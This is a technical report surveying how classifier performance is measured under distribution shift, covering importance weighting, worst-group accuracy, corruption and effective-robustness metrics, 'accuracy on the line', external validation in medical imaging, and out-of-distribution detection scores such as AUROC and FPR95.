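The same difficulty arises for every method. A two-label classifier that is 92% accurate on the training distribution would be only 8% accurate on a deployment distribution with the same inputs but every label reversed. Inspecting the new inputs would not reveal the problem, because they are the same as the old ones. No classifier could do well on both distributions, because its two accuracies always add up to 100%.

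Even the usual expectation that not every label will reverse is an assumption about how the training and test distributions are related. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have to restrict both the type and the degree of shift, and that a model can hardly handle all the solvable shifts at once.

One option is to assume that the shift is small. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, summarise older theory of this kind, which bounds the change in accuracy by a distance between the distributions $D$ and $D'$:

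$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D').$$

The distance can be total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ assign to any one event. In the bad winter, ten percentage points of probability move from patients without pneumonia to patients with it, so accuracy can't change by more than 10 points. But if a new scanner tints every image slightly, the distance can be close to 1, and the bound then allows almost any accuracy. The tint might make no difference to the classifier, but the bound is the same for every classifier.

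Assuming covariate shift gives a more useful result. Importance weighting, which the previous section introduced with weights on pairs of inputs and labels, now needs weights on inputs only:

$$R_{\text{deployment}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{training}}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{deployment}}(x)}{P_{\text{training}}(x)}.$$

The factor $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in both distributions and cancels. Developers can therefore estimate the weights from unlabelled deployment images and keep using their old labels.

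Suppose a classifier is right on 96% of younger patients and 80% of elderly ones. The test set is 75% younger patients, so accuracy on it is 92%. In deployment, 75% of patients are elderly. Weighting each younger patient in the test set by 1/3 and each elderly one by 3 gives an accuracy of 0.25 × 96% + 0.75 × 80% = 84%. This is the accuracy the hospital will see, and calculating it requires no newly labeled images.

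Weighting makes the estimate less precise. A standard approximation for the effective size of a weighted sample is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which in this example is about 430 for 1,000 test images. If only 1% of the test set were elderly and half of the deployment patients were, the effective size would be about 40. Weighting also requires that every input that can occur in deployment had some probability of occurring in training.

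Weighting is more dependable for estimating performance than for improving it. Reweighting changes how a simple classifier trades errors on younger patients against errors on elderly ones, but it has little effect on a flexible classifier that already fits both groups of training images perfectly. Developers cannot confirm from unlabelled images that $P(y\mid x)$ has stayed the same, so they need at least some labels from deployment.

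### Accuracy after the shift, on average and in the worst group

Developers can measure accuracy directly if they have a labelled sample from after the shift. Comparing this accuracy with the original takes more care, because the new test set might be harder or have more wrong labels.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. As precautions, they used shifted test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, and they cut the original test set to match when a shifted set covered fewer categories. One shifted set was ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the models' lower accuracy on ImageNetV2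 is hard to attribute to more difficult pictures.

Average accuracy on the shifted set depends on that set's mix of inputs. If the mix may change again, it is better to report the accuracy of the worst group, $\min_g \mathrm{acc}_g(f)$. One task in *Wilds* is to classify land use in satellite images. The test images were all taken later than the training images, but both come from the same regions of the world. If a model correctly labels 55% of the test images from the Americas but only 33% of those from Africa, its worst region, then its worst-group accuracy is 33%.

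Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on overall accuracy if subpopulation shift is the only change. If the images within each region stay the same and only the regions' shares change, overall accuracy can't fall below the worst region's 33%, because it is a weighted average of the regional accuracies. The bound doesn't cover groups that nobody defined, and a rare group's score may be based on very few test examples. *Wilds* uses the worst group for subpopulation shift, but typically uses the average when the test data come from hospitals (which doctors would call external validation) or cameras absent from training.

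Worst-group accuracy before a shift might not predict worst-group accuracy afterwards. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied provenance shift, in which the frequency of each label changes within each source of the data. If most of the pneumonia cases in a training set came from one hospital, a classifier could do well by recognising the hospital, until another hospital started sending most of the cases. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on the original data did not correlate strongly with worst-group accuracy after the shift. The size of the shift was a much better predictor, and the relationship was roughly linear. The paper suggests measuring this relationship in a stress test and using it to estimate performance in deployment. This looks practical, although five runs that differ only in their random seeds are too few to establish that the two accuracies are unrelated.

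### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created their shift artificially. For ImageNet-C, they applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each classifier's error by that of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

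$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The overall score is the mean of this over the 15 corruptions.

Suppose a classifier's error rates on blurred images are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% as the blur gets worse, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The classifier's corruption error is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, which is 200/400, or 50%. Its average error rate is 40%, and the two figures are easy to confuse.

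A classifier can also have a low corruption error because it is more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. If the clean error is 10% for the new classifier and 44% for AlexNet, blur adds an average of 30 points to the new classifier's error and 36 to AlexNet's, so the relative corruption error is 30/36, or 83%. Although the new classifier makes half as many mistakes as AlexNet on blurred images, blur increases its error by almost as much.

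Models with nearly the same accuracy on clean images can differ widely on corrupted ones. Two models that Taori and colleagues tested scored 79.8% and 79.9% on ImageNet, but averaged 43.4% and 65.6% on corrupted images. The second model's developers had trained it on artificially altered images. A corruption score is a reasonable way to compare two such models, but a poor forecast of the accuracy a particular user will get, because it gives equal weight to 15 corruptions at five severities and no user's images have that mix. Whether it predicts performance under natural shifts is a separate question.

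### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% when the distribution shifts, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate after the shift, but it loses almost three times as much accuracy. To separate robustness from accuracy, they compare a model's accuracy after the shift with what they would expect from an ordinary model with the same original accuracy.

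They plotted 78 standard models, with original accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and fitted a trend line. Write $\beta(a)$ for the shifted accuracy that this line gives for an original accuracy of $a$. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above the line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is original accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is shifted accuracy.

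The most accurate model tested, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), scored 88.3% on ImageNet. For that score, the line predicts an accuracy $\beta$ of 79.7% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 8.6 points. The model scored 80.8%, a drop of 7.5 points, so its effective robustness is 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points, and it avoided about an eighth of the expected loss. Google had trained it with an additional 300 million images. Another model trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points, so the extra data can't be the whole explanation.

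The line is straight only because Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy $a$ to $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. On that scale, a drop from 88.3% to 79.7% is the same size as a drop from 76% to about 62%. An ordinary model with lower original accuracy should therefore lose more percentage points, and comparing raw drops would wrongly make it look less robust.

A technique can have positive effective robustness $\rho$ and still not be worth using, because it might lower both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is shifted accuracy with the technique minus shifted accuracy without it. On one set of video frames, where a model had to label every frame in a short sequence correctly, models hardened against adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their average relative robustness was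 −8.5 points, so the hardening made them less accurate on those frames on average.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compared ordinary classifiers, which learn only to tell classes apart, with generative classifiers, which learn what the images of each class look like and pick the class that makes the input most probable. The generative classifiers had better shifted or worst-group accuracy on all five datasets tested. In some cases both kinds lay on the same trend line, so higher original accuracy could explain the gain. In others the generative classifiers showed effective robustness, meaning that they did better after the shift than ordinary classifiers with the same original accuracy.

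*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) instead defines effective robustness as shifted accuracy divided by original accuracy. One typical model might drop from 76% to 62% and another from 88.3% to 79.7%. Both lie on the line on the stretched scale just described, so $\rho$ is zero for both, but their ratios are 0.82 and 0.90. The ratio therefore increases with original accuracy along the line, an effect that Taori and colleagues wanted to remove.

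### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness depends on a linear relationship between models' original and shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues looked for this relationship in many more settings, with over 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example, to large neural networks. Some of their results follow, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for, again on a stretched scale.

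| Original test set | Shifted test set | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | New photographs, collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras absent from training | 0.881 | 66 |
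| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras absent from training | 0.536 | 63 |

Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". For CIFAR-10 and its new photographs, changing a model's size, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training data moved models along the line but not off it. If that held everywhere, ordinary work on accuracy could mostly replace robustness research.

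The line is of limited help to a hospital with a new scanner because it differs for each pair of test sets. Finding its slope takes labelled images from the new scanner and several models to test on them. Without these, the hospital can guess that its most accurate model will still be its best, but it can't tell whether to expect that model to be 90% or 60% accurate.

Some shifts show no clear linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data, and Miller and colleagues found several of them. The correlation weakened when they added random (Gaussian) noise to CIFAR-10 images. It was also weaker on Camelyon17, where a classifier looks for tumours in tissue samples and the test samples come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new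 one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, and heavily altering the training images only reduced it.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy on shifted data can fall as accuracy on the original distribution rises. On Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds for each and one to ten passes over the data. Within nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the original hospitals and lowered it on the new one. They also trained sets of classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another, which produced a wider range of models and made the inverse relationship obvious.

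Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this inverse correlation because of how those studies chose their models. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band and the downward trends were no longer visible. Original accuracy then seemed unrelated to shifted accuracy, although within each network higher original accuracy had gone with lower shifted accuracy. They also found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. One consisted of abstracts of scientific papers, which a model had to sort into 172 subjects. Its test abstracts came from a different period than its training abstracts.

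The trend appeared under ordinary training as well as under the penalty for similarity, which produces classifiers that few developers would build. Developers routinely decide when to stop training by checking accuracy on held-out original data. In cases like these, they then train past the point where the model would have done best after the shift.

Label errors in training data are one possible cause of failure under distribution shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, proved for a linear classifier that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant ("nuisance") features can produce large errors after a shift. Roughly, to fit a wrong label, a classifier must use something that distinguishes the mislabelled example, which can be an irrelevant feature. Relying on that feature may have little effect on accuracy until the feature's distribution changes.

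### Whether benchmarks with a line test the right thing

A spurious correlation is a relationship in the training data that helps a model there but fails elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model learned to rely on the tube. It would do badly on patients without one, including everyone not yet diagnosed.

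If models commonly learn such shortcuts, gains in accuracy on the original data should often lower accuracy on the shifted data. Accuracy on the line suggests that this seldom happens. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the benchmarks, arguing that a test set can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, gives a more exact condition, that the spurious correlation must reverse in the shifted data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

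Suppose one classifier uses only the lung and is 85% accurate everywhere, while another also uses the tube and is 95% accurate on the original data. If the shifted test set comes from a second hospital that also images patients after treatment, the second classifier might score 93%, which would suggest that models with higher original accuracy do better after the shift. If the test set contains only patients who have just arrived, the second classifier might score 65%, below the first. Testing more models on the first kind of benchmark can't reveal this problem.

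Salaudeen and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. They showed that when those conditions hold, accuracy on the line (the strong correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy) disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined, which included datasets from *Wilds*, still showed this correlation. They recommend that researchers favor benchmarks without it, and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations in the data.

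The argument seems sound in its central step, that a line across a benchmark is no evidence that models have avoided shortcuts. But the line can still predict performance well in deployments that resemble the benchmark, and many real shifts may be this mild. The absence of a line does not guarantee a good benchmark either, because label errors can also remove the line, as Sanyal and colleagues showed. Someone still has to identify the shortcut and check that it fails in the test data.

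Even when models' accuracies on the original and shifted test sets fall on a rising line, the shifted set can contain many inputs that don't follow the trend. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding images in a shifted test set on which models with higher original accuracy do worse. The subsets it found sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Overall accuracy can still rise in such cases. If a better model gets 90 more images right in one half of a 1,000-image set and 30 fewer in the other, its overall accuracy is 6 points higher. The size of the subsets and the similar content of their images are harder to dismiss than their mere existence, because a search like this will always find some images that favour weaker models. The average would mislead a developer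 whose users mostly send images of that type.

### When the training data already contain the shift

All of these measures depend on the test set differing from the training data. That was easy to arrange when researchers trained models on ImageNet, which had few blurred or noisy pictures, and tested them on ImageNet-C. It is much harder with models trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

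Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found examples of all four categories of ImageNet-C corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) in LAION, a very large public collection of web images. A high score on ImageNet-C could therefore mean that a web-trained model copes with unfamiliar distortions, or that its training data included many examples of these ones. Their paper, *LAION-C*, cites a smaller-scale precedent from 2021, a study which found that some ways of altering training images improved ImageNet-C scores only because the alterations resembled the test corruptions.

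This overlap is no problem for a user whose camera produces blurred pictures, because the model handles blur, even if it learned to do so from blurred images. But the score no longer supports the claim that the model will handle distortions absent from its training data.

To test that claim, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller photographs, and another covers it with unrelated image patches ("stickers"). They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories. The resulting benchmark, LAION-C, has over 130,000 test images, and they used it to evaluate 58 vision models. Scores varied far more than on older benchmarks. Among nine models trained on LAION images, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average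 of about 10 on other common test sets.

A test can also be hard because the distortion has destroyed the information needed to answer. Li and colleagues checked this by training one large model on distorted images of the same kinds:

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Mosaic of small photographs | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
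| Geometric shapes on top | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers on top | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distorted inputs still contained most of the information, but the model had not learned to use it. This supports the view that the distortions were unfamiliar. The low scores are weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues adjusted the strongest level of each distortion until either people or a particular model did no better than chance.

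Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. On the stickers, shapes and altered brightness, the best model was far more accurate than the best person. On the other three distortions the two were about equal, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on distorted images. But the models made different mistakes from people, and the researchers suspect that the models used cues such as background pixels. Participants saw each image for only 2.5 seconds, so the comparison is with quick human judgement.

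Researchers still use the older test sets. In August 2026, *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* measured robustness on ImageNetV2 and on collections of sketches, artworks and difficult photographs, with ImageNet-C as a secondary test. These tests are valid as long as the training data lack such images, which researchers can check only if they know what the training data were. Like ImageNet-C, LAION-C could stop being a test of distribution shift, because it is public. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it, but a company that collects images from the web may do so by accident.

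Web-scale training also makes effective robustness harder to interpret. The baseline comes from models trained on ImageNet, so the ImageNet test set matches their training distribution and ImageNetV2 is shifted from it. Neither test set matches the training distribution of a model trained on the web. If such a model scores above the baseline, it may be more robust, or it may only lack the advantage on ImageNet that the other models got from training on it.

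### Separating stability from performance

Controlling both the training data and the test set is the surest way to know that they differ. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro and colleagues did this for programs that predict where road users will go next. They ranked or grouped existing driving scenes by some property, withheld the scenes at one extreme, and trained every model from scratch on the rest. Besides the test with deleted road users, they built one that withheld the most safety-relevant scenes and one that withheld unusual road layouts.

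Their two scores, quality and stability, come from the same formula with different reference models. For an error measure $m$, a predictor $p$ and a reference $r$, the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m^{r}_{\text{seen}}}{m^{p}_{\text{seen}}} \cdot \frac{m^{r}_{\text{unseen}}}{m^{p}_{\text{unseen}}}},$$

where "seen" refers to held-back scenes that resemble the training data and "unseen" to the withheld extreme. Navarro and colleagues average this over five error measures and then over the three tests. The reference is the naive predictor for quality, and the model's own result on a random split for stability.

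On the road-layout test, we measure error as the distance between the real end point and the closest of six predicted ones. Wayformer's errors are 2.72 m on seen scenes and 2.93 m on unseen ones, compared with 8.04 m and 7.68 m for the naive predictor, so its quality on this measure is $\sqrt{2.96 \times 2.62} \approx 2.78$. With a random split, Wayformer's errors were 2.31 m and 2.33 m, so its stability is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.79} \approx 0.82$. Wayformer is almost three times as good as the naive predictor, and about a fifth worse than it was without the shift.

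Navarro and colleagues report that the two scores rank the models in nearly opposite orders. The table shows the models' average scores over all three tests, and their average stability without the road-layout test.

| Predictor | Quality | Stability | Stability without road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
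| SceneTransformer | 1.77 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 |

The naive predictor's lead in stability comes entirely from the road-layout test, where it scored 1.19. A score above 1 means that its errors were smaller than with the random split, and they were smaller on both seen and unseen scenes. Both splits divide the same collection of scenes, so the shift is unlikely to be the cause. This training run probably just happened to produce a better model, as each model had only one run per test. Without the road-layout test, the naive predictor falls to fourth place, and Wayformer and MTR are nearly tied for first. The distinction between quality and stability is therefore useful, but the evidence for a trade-off between them is weak.

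The measured effect of distribution shift also depends on the choice of error measure. When Navarro and colleagues withheld the most safety-relevant scenes, the end-point error rose by an average of 11% from seen to unseen scenes, while the rate of collisions between predicted paths and other road users rose by 26%. Wayformer, MTR and SceneTransformer estimated positions much better than the naive predictor, but their predicted paths ran into other road users more often. A single quality score hides this difference, which matters to a company choosing software for a car.

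## Inputs from outside the sampled population

A chest X-ray classifier misread an infant's X-ray because the four hospitals that supplied its training images had provided only images of adults. This report calls an input "out-of-population" if it comes from a group, site or category absent from the training sample. The term has no agreed technical definition.

The closest formal definition covers only some of these inputs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noticed that even the seminal papers on OOD detection never defined OOD data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images, they propose that a distribution is OOD if practically all of its input-label pairs have zero probability under the training distribution. A photograph of a car meets this condition for a classifier of animals, because the label "car" never occurs in training. But they count an image as in-distribution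 if its correct label is one of the classifier's, however odd the image looks. By that rule, the infant's X-ray is in-distribution, although the sampled population included no infants.

If one of a classifier's labels is correct for the input, as for the infant or a patient from a new hospital, the classifier should assign that label, and developers can use external validation to check whether it does. If none is correct, as when someone shows an airplane to a classifier of cats and dogs, the classifier should reject the input, and developers need to measure how reliably it does so.

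### External validation

*Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes external validation as testing a system on adequately sized datasets from institutions that did not provide its training data. A held-out test set from the training hospitals cannot replace this, because it shares their equipment and habits. The paper mentions a pneumonia classifier that could recognise the hospital department and equipment in an X-ray, and had learned to associate portable X-ray machines with pneumonia. That association would have raised its score on test images from the same hospitals.

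They also cite a system that detects abnormal chest X-rays. With a fixed threshold for "abnormal", its specificity (the share of normal X-rays it correctly clears) ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five independent datasets. At those rates, 1,000 normal X-rays would produce 434 false alarms on the worst dataset and none on the best.

Such a range can occur even if the system tells normal from abnormal equally well at every site. If a new scanner raises every image's score by the same amount, the images keep their order, and a higher threshold would restore the old specificity. But finding that threshold takes labelled images from the new site. Kelly and colleagues suggest that each healthcare provider put together a test set that represents its own patients and that developers can't use for training.

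External validation was rare in 2019. Kelly and colleagues cite a review that found it in only 6% of 516 medical imaging studies. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of machine learning for kidney disease and found external validation in 21 (12%), of which 17 tested the model in another region or institution and 4 used an independent cohort. Another 12 studies held out part of their own data, and the other 136 had no clearly identifiable test of either kind. The two reviews cover different fields and use different criteria, so the difference between 6% and 12% is not evidence of a trend.

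Models often score lower at a new site. One model of kidney disease progression had an AUC of 0.93 on internal data and 0.85 on external data. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who gets worse than to one who doesn't. Suleiman and colleagues see such drops as an expected difficulty of moving a model to a new population, not as a failure of the model. That seems fair, but a hospital considering buying the model should expect an AUC nearer 0.85.

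Passing tests at one or two external sites is weak evidence that a model will work at others. Suppose a classifier passes its test at five hospitals chosen at random. A classifier that would fail at 45% of all hospitals would still do this with probability $0.55^5$, or about 5%, so five passes rule out only failure rates above about 45% at 95% confidence. Testing more patients at the same five hospitals doesn't lower this limit.

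### Scores for rejecting an input

Research on detecting out-of-population inputs mostly concerns inputs that none of the classifier's labels fit. This report calls these inputs outsiders and all others insiders. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" has to return one of them for a picture of an airplane, so developers add a detector. The detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$, accepts the input if $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise rejects it. Three kinds of score are common.

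Softmax confidence comes from the classifier's own output. The last layer of the network produces a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each label $k$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The score is the largest $p_k$. An image with logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" gets a confidence of 95%. An image with logits of 1 and −2 also gets 95%, because the score depends only on the difference between the logits. A variant called the energy score, $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, also depends on their overall size. It is 4.05 for the first image and 1.05 for the second, so it can flag an image with weak evidence for both labels.

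Feature distance uses the layer before the last, whose outputs $h(x)$ are called features. Developers compute the mean features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training set and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary. The Mahalanobis score is then

$$S(x) = -\min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c),$$

or minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for more where the training features vary little. If the features are uncorrelated, being 2 units off adds 1 to the distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 2, and 16 for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5.

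To compute a density score, developers train a generative model on the training inputs without their labels, then take the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to a new input.

Developers set the threshold the same way for all three. They compute the scores of, for example, 1,000 held-out insiders and place $\tau$ so that the 950 highest pass. This requires no outsiders. But as *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) explains, insider data only let developers choose how many insiders to reject by mistake. To weigh that against the number of outsiders caught, they would need examples of outsiders.

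### Why high density does not mean typical

Density seems like the most principled of these scores, yet it can be higher for outsiders than for insiders. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* gives an example with a single number as the input. Insiders follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this curve perfectly. Outsiders follow a much narrower curve with the same mean and variance $\varepsilon^2$. The average log density under the model is

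$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\text{ for insiders}, \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \;\text{ for outsiders}.$$

Outsiders therefore score higher whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gap is about 0.5. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and if each independently followed this pattern, the gaps would add up to about 1,500. The outsiders lie near the centre of the insiders' distribution, where the density is highest but, as in the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, there are practically no insiders.

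This may also be why the model trained on animals and vehicles did not assign low densities to photographs of house numbers, whose pixel values have roughly the same mean and less variance. One remedy is a typicality test, which rejects an input if its density is unusually high or unusually low. Bomatter and colleagues found that this only partly solves the problem. Researchers also disagree about the explanation, and some blame errors in the fitted models instead. Bomatter and colleagues run a generative model backwards, using one that turns random noise into images by reversible steps. An image from the sampled population should become ordinary noise, so they test whether the resulting numbers follow a bell curve and are free of patterns. Their method beat the density-based ones when they trained on one image collection and used another as the out-of-population inputs.

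A perfect model of the sampled population is not always the best detector of inputs from outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li and colleagues, gives an example in which inputs from the population have mean 0 and outside inputs have mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the population gives a random input from it a higher density than a random outside input about 86% of the time. A model centred far to the left fits the data very badly, but does so 92% of the time because it always gives the smaller number the higher density. Choosing that model, however, requires knowing that the outside inputs lie to the right.

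### Measuring a detector

The percentages in that example are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a random insider scores higher than a random outsider, with ties counting as half. If three insiders score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two outsiders score 0.7 and 0.3, the insider scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone using a detector has to choose a threshold.

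The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance, or FPR95, is the share of outsiders that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of insiders. Lower is better. This definition treats insiders as the positive cases, but Zhang and colleagues treat outsiders as positive. Under that convention, FPR95 is the share of insiders that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of outsiders, which is generally a different number. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

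Neither metric considers whether the classifier labels the accepted insiders correctly. Selective prediction does. In this approach, the classifier answers only the inputs with the highest scores and leaves the rest to someone else. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \Pr\big(S(x) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \Pr\big(f(x) \ne y \mid S(x) \ge \tau\big).$$

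The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. Suppose a classifier mislabels 80 of 1,000 X-rays, so its risk is 8% at full coverage. If the 200 X-rays with the lowest scores include 56 of the mistakes, rejecting them leaves 24 mistakes in 800 answers, or a risk of 3% at 80% coverage. If the score were unrelated to mistakes, the risk would stay near 8% at any coverage. A hospital whose radiologists have time to read 200 of every 1,000 images could use the curve to see how much rejecting that many would lower the classifier's risk.

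A risk-coverage curve can also include out-of-population inputs, since every answer to one is wrong. The curve then depends on the proportion of these inputs in the test set, which should match the proportion expected in use.

### Most rejections can be false alarms

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how common outsiders are, but the share of rejected inputs that are outsiders does. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of insiders and rejects 80% of outsiders, and 1 input in 100 is an outsider. Out of 10,000 inputs, it rejects 80 of the 100 outsiders and 495 of the 9,900 insiders, so only 80 of the 575 rejected inputs, or about 14%, are outsiders.

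| Outsiders among inputs | Outsiders rejected per 10,000 inputs | Insiders rejected per 10,000 inputs | Share of rejections that are outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The detector is the same in every row, with an FPR95 of 20%. This effect also made most of the clinic's positive results false alarms when few patients had pneumonia.

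The same arithmetic applies to a single input. Let $\alpha$ be the share of outsiders and $LR$ the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the input is among outsiders than among insiders. Then

$$\Pr(\text{outsider} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, LR}{\alpha\, LR + 1 - \alpha}.$$

If 1 input in 100 is an outsider, the likelihood ratio $LR$ has to exceed 99 before an input is more likely to be an outsider than an insider. No other score has a higher AUROC than $LR$, but computing $LR$ requires knowing the outsiders' distribution.

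### Near and far outsiders

Benchmarks divide out-of-population inputs into near ones, which resemble the sampled population, and far ones, which do not. CIFAR-10, for example, consists of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. In OpenOOD, the near inputs for CIFAR-10 are photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and the far inputs are mostly digits, textures and scenes.

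Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate ImageNet's near and far outsiders by meaning because its 1,000 categories are so varied, so they grouped the outsider sets by how well detectors did on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near outsiders by definition. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* provides better evidence. It used a separate model to sort images into eight levels by how much their content differed from ImageNet's, and the AUROC of softmax confidence rose by an average of 5.6 points with each level of greater difference.

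Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and found that none was best everywhere. On ImageNet, with a standard network, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 76.0% on near outsiders and 85.2% on far ones. ASH, a newer method that modifies the network's features before scoring, reached 78.2% and 95.7%, a gain of about 2 points on near outsiders and over 10 on far ones. On CIFAR-10's near outsiders, ASH did much worse than softmax confidence (75.3% against 88.0%).

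*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) gives more recent results on OpenOOD's ImageNet sets for ten methods, including the paper's own, OCO. OCO divides an image into six parts, predicts a label for each and checks whether that combination of labels occurred in the training images. A dog and a shark together in the sea would be suspicious even if the dog alone looked normal. The table gives results with DINOv2, a large pretrained image network.

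| Outsiders | Group | FPR95, energy score | FPR95, OCO | Lowest FPR95 of the ten | AUROC, OCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (980 other ImageNet categories) | Near | 83.6% | 78.4% | 78.4% | 72.1% |
| NINCO (hand-checked photographs) | Near | 64.7% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 81.3% |
| iNaturalist (wild species) | Far | 14.2% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 97.5% |
| Textures | Far | 71.7% | 18.4% | 12.6% | 94.4% |
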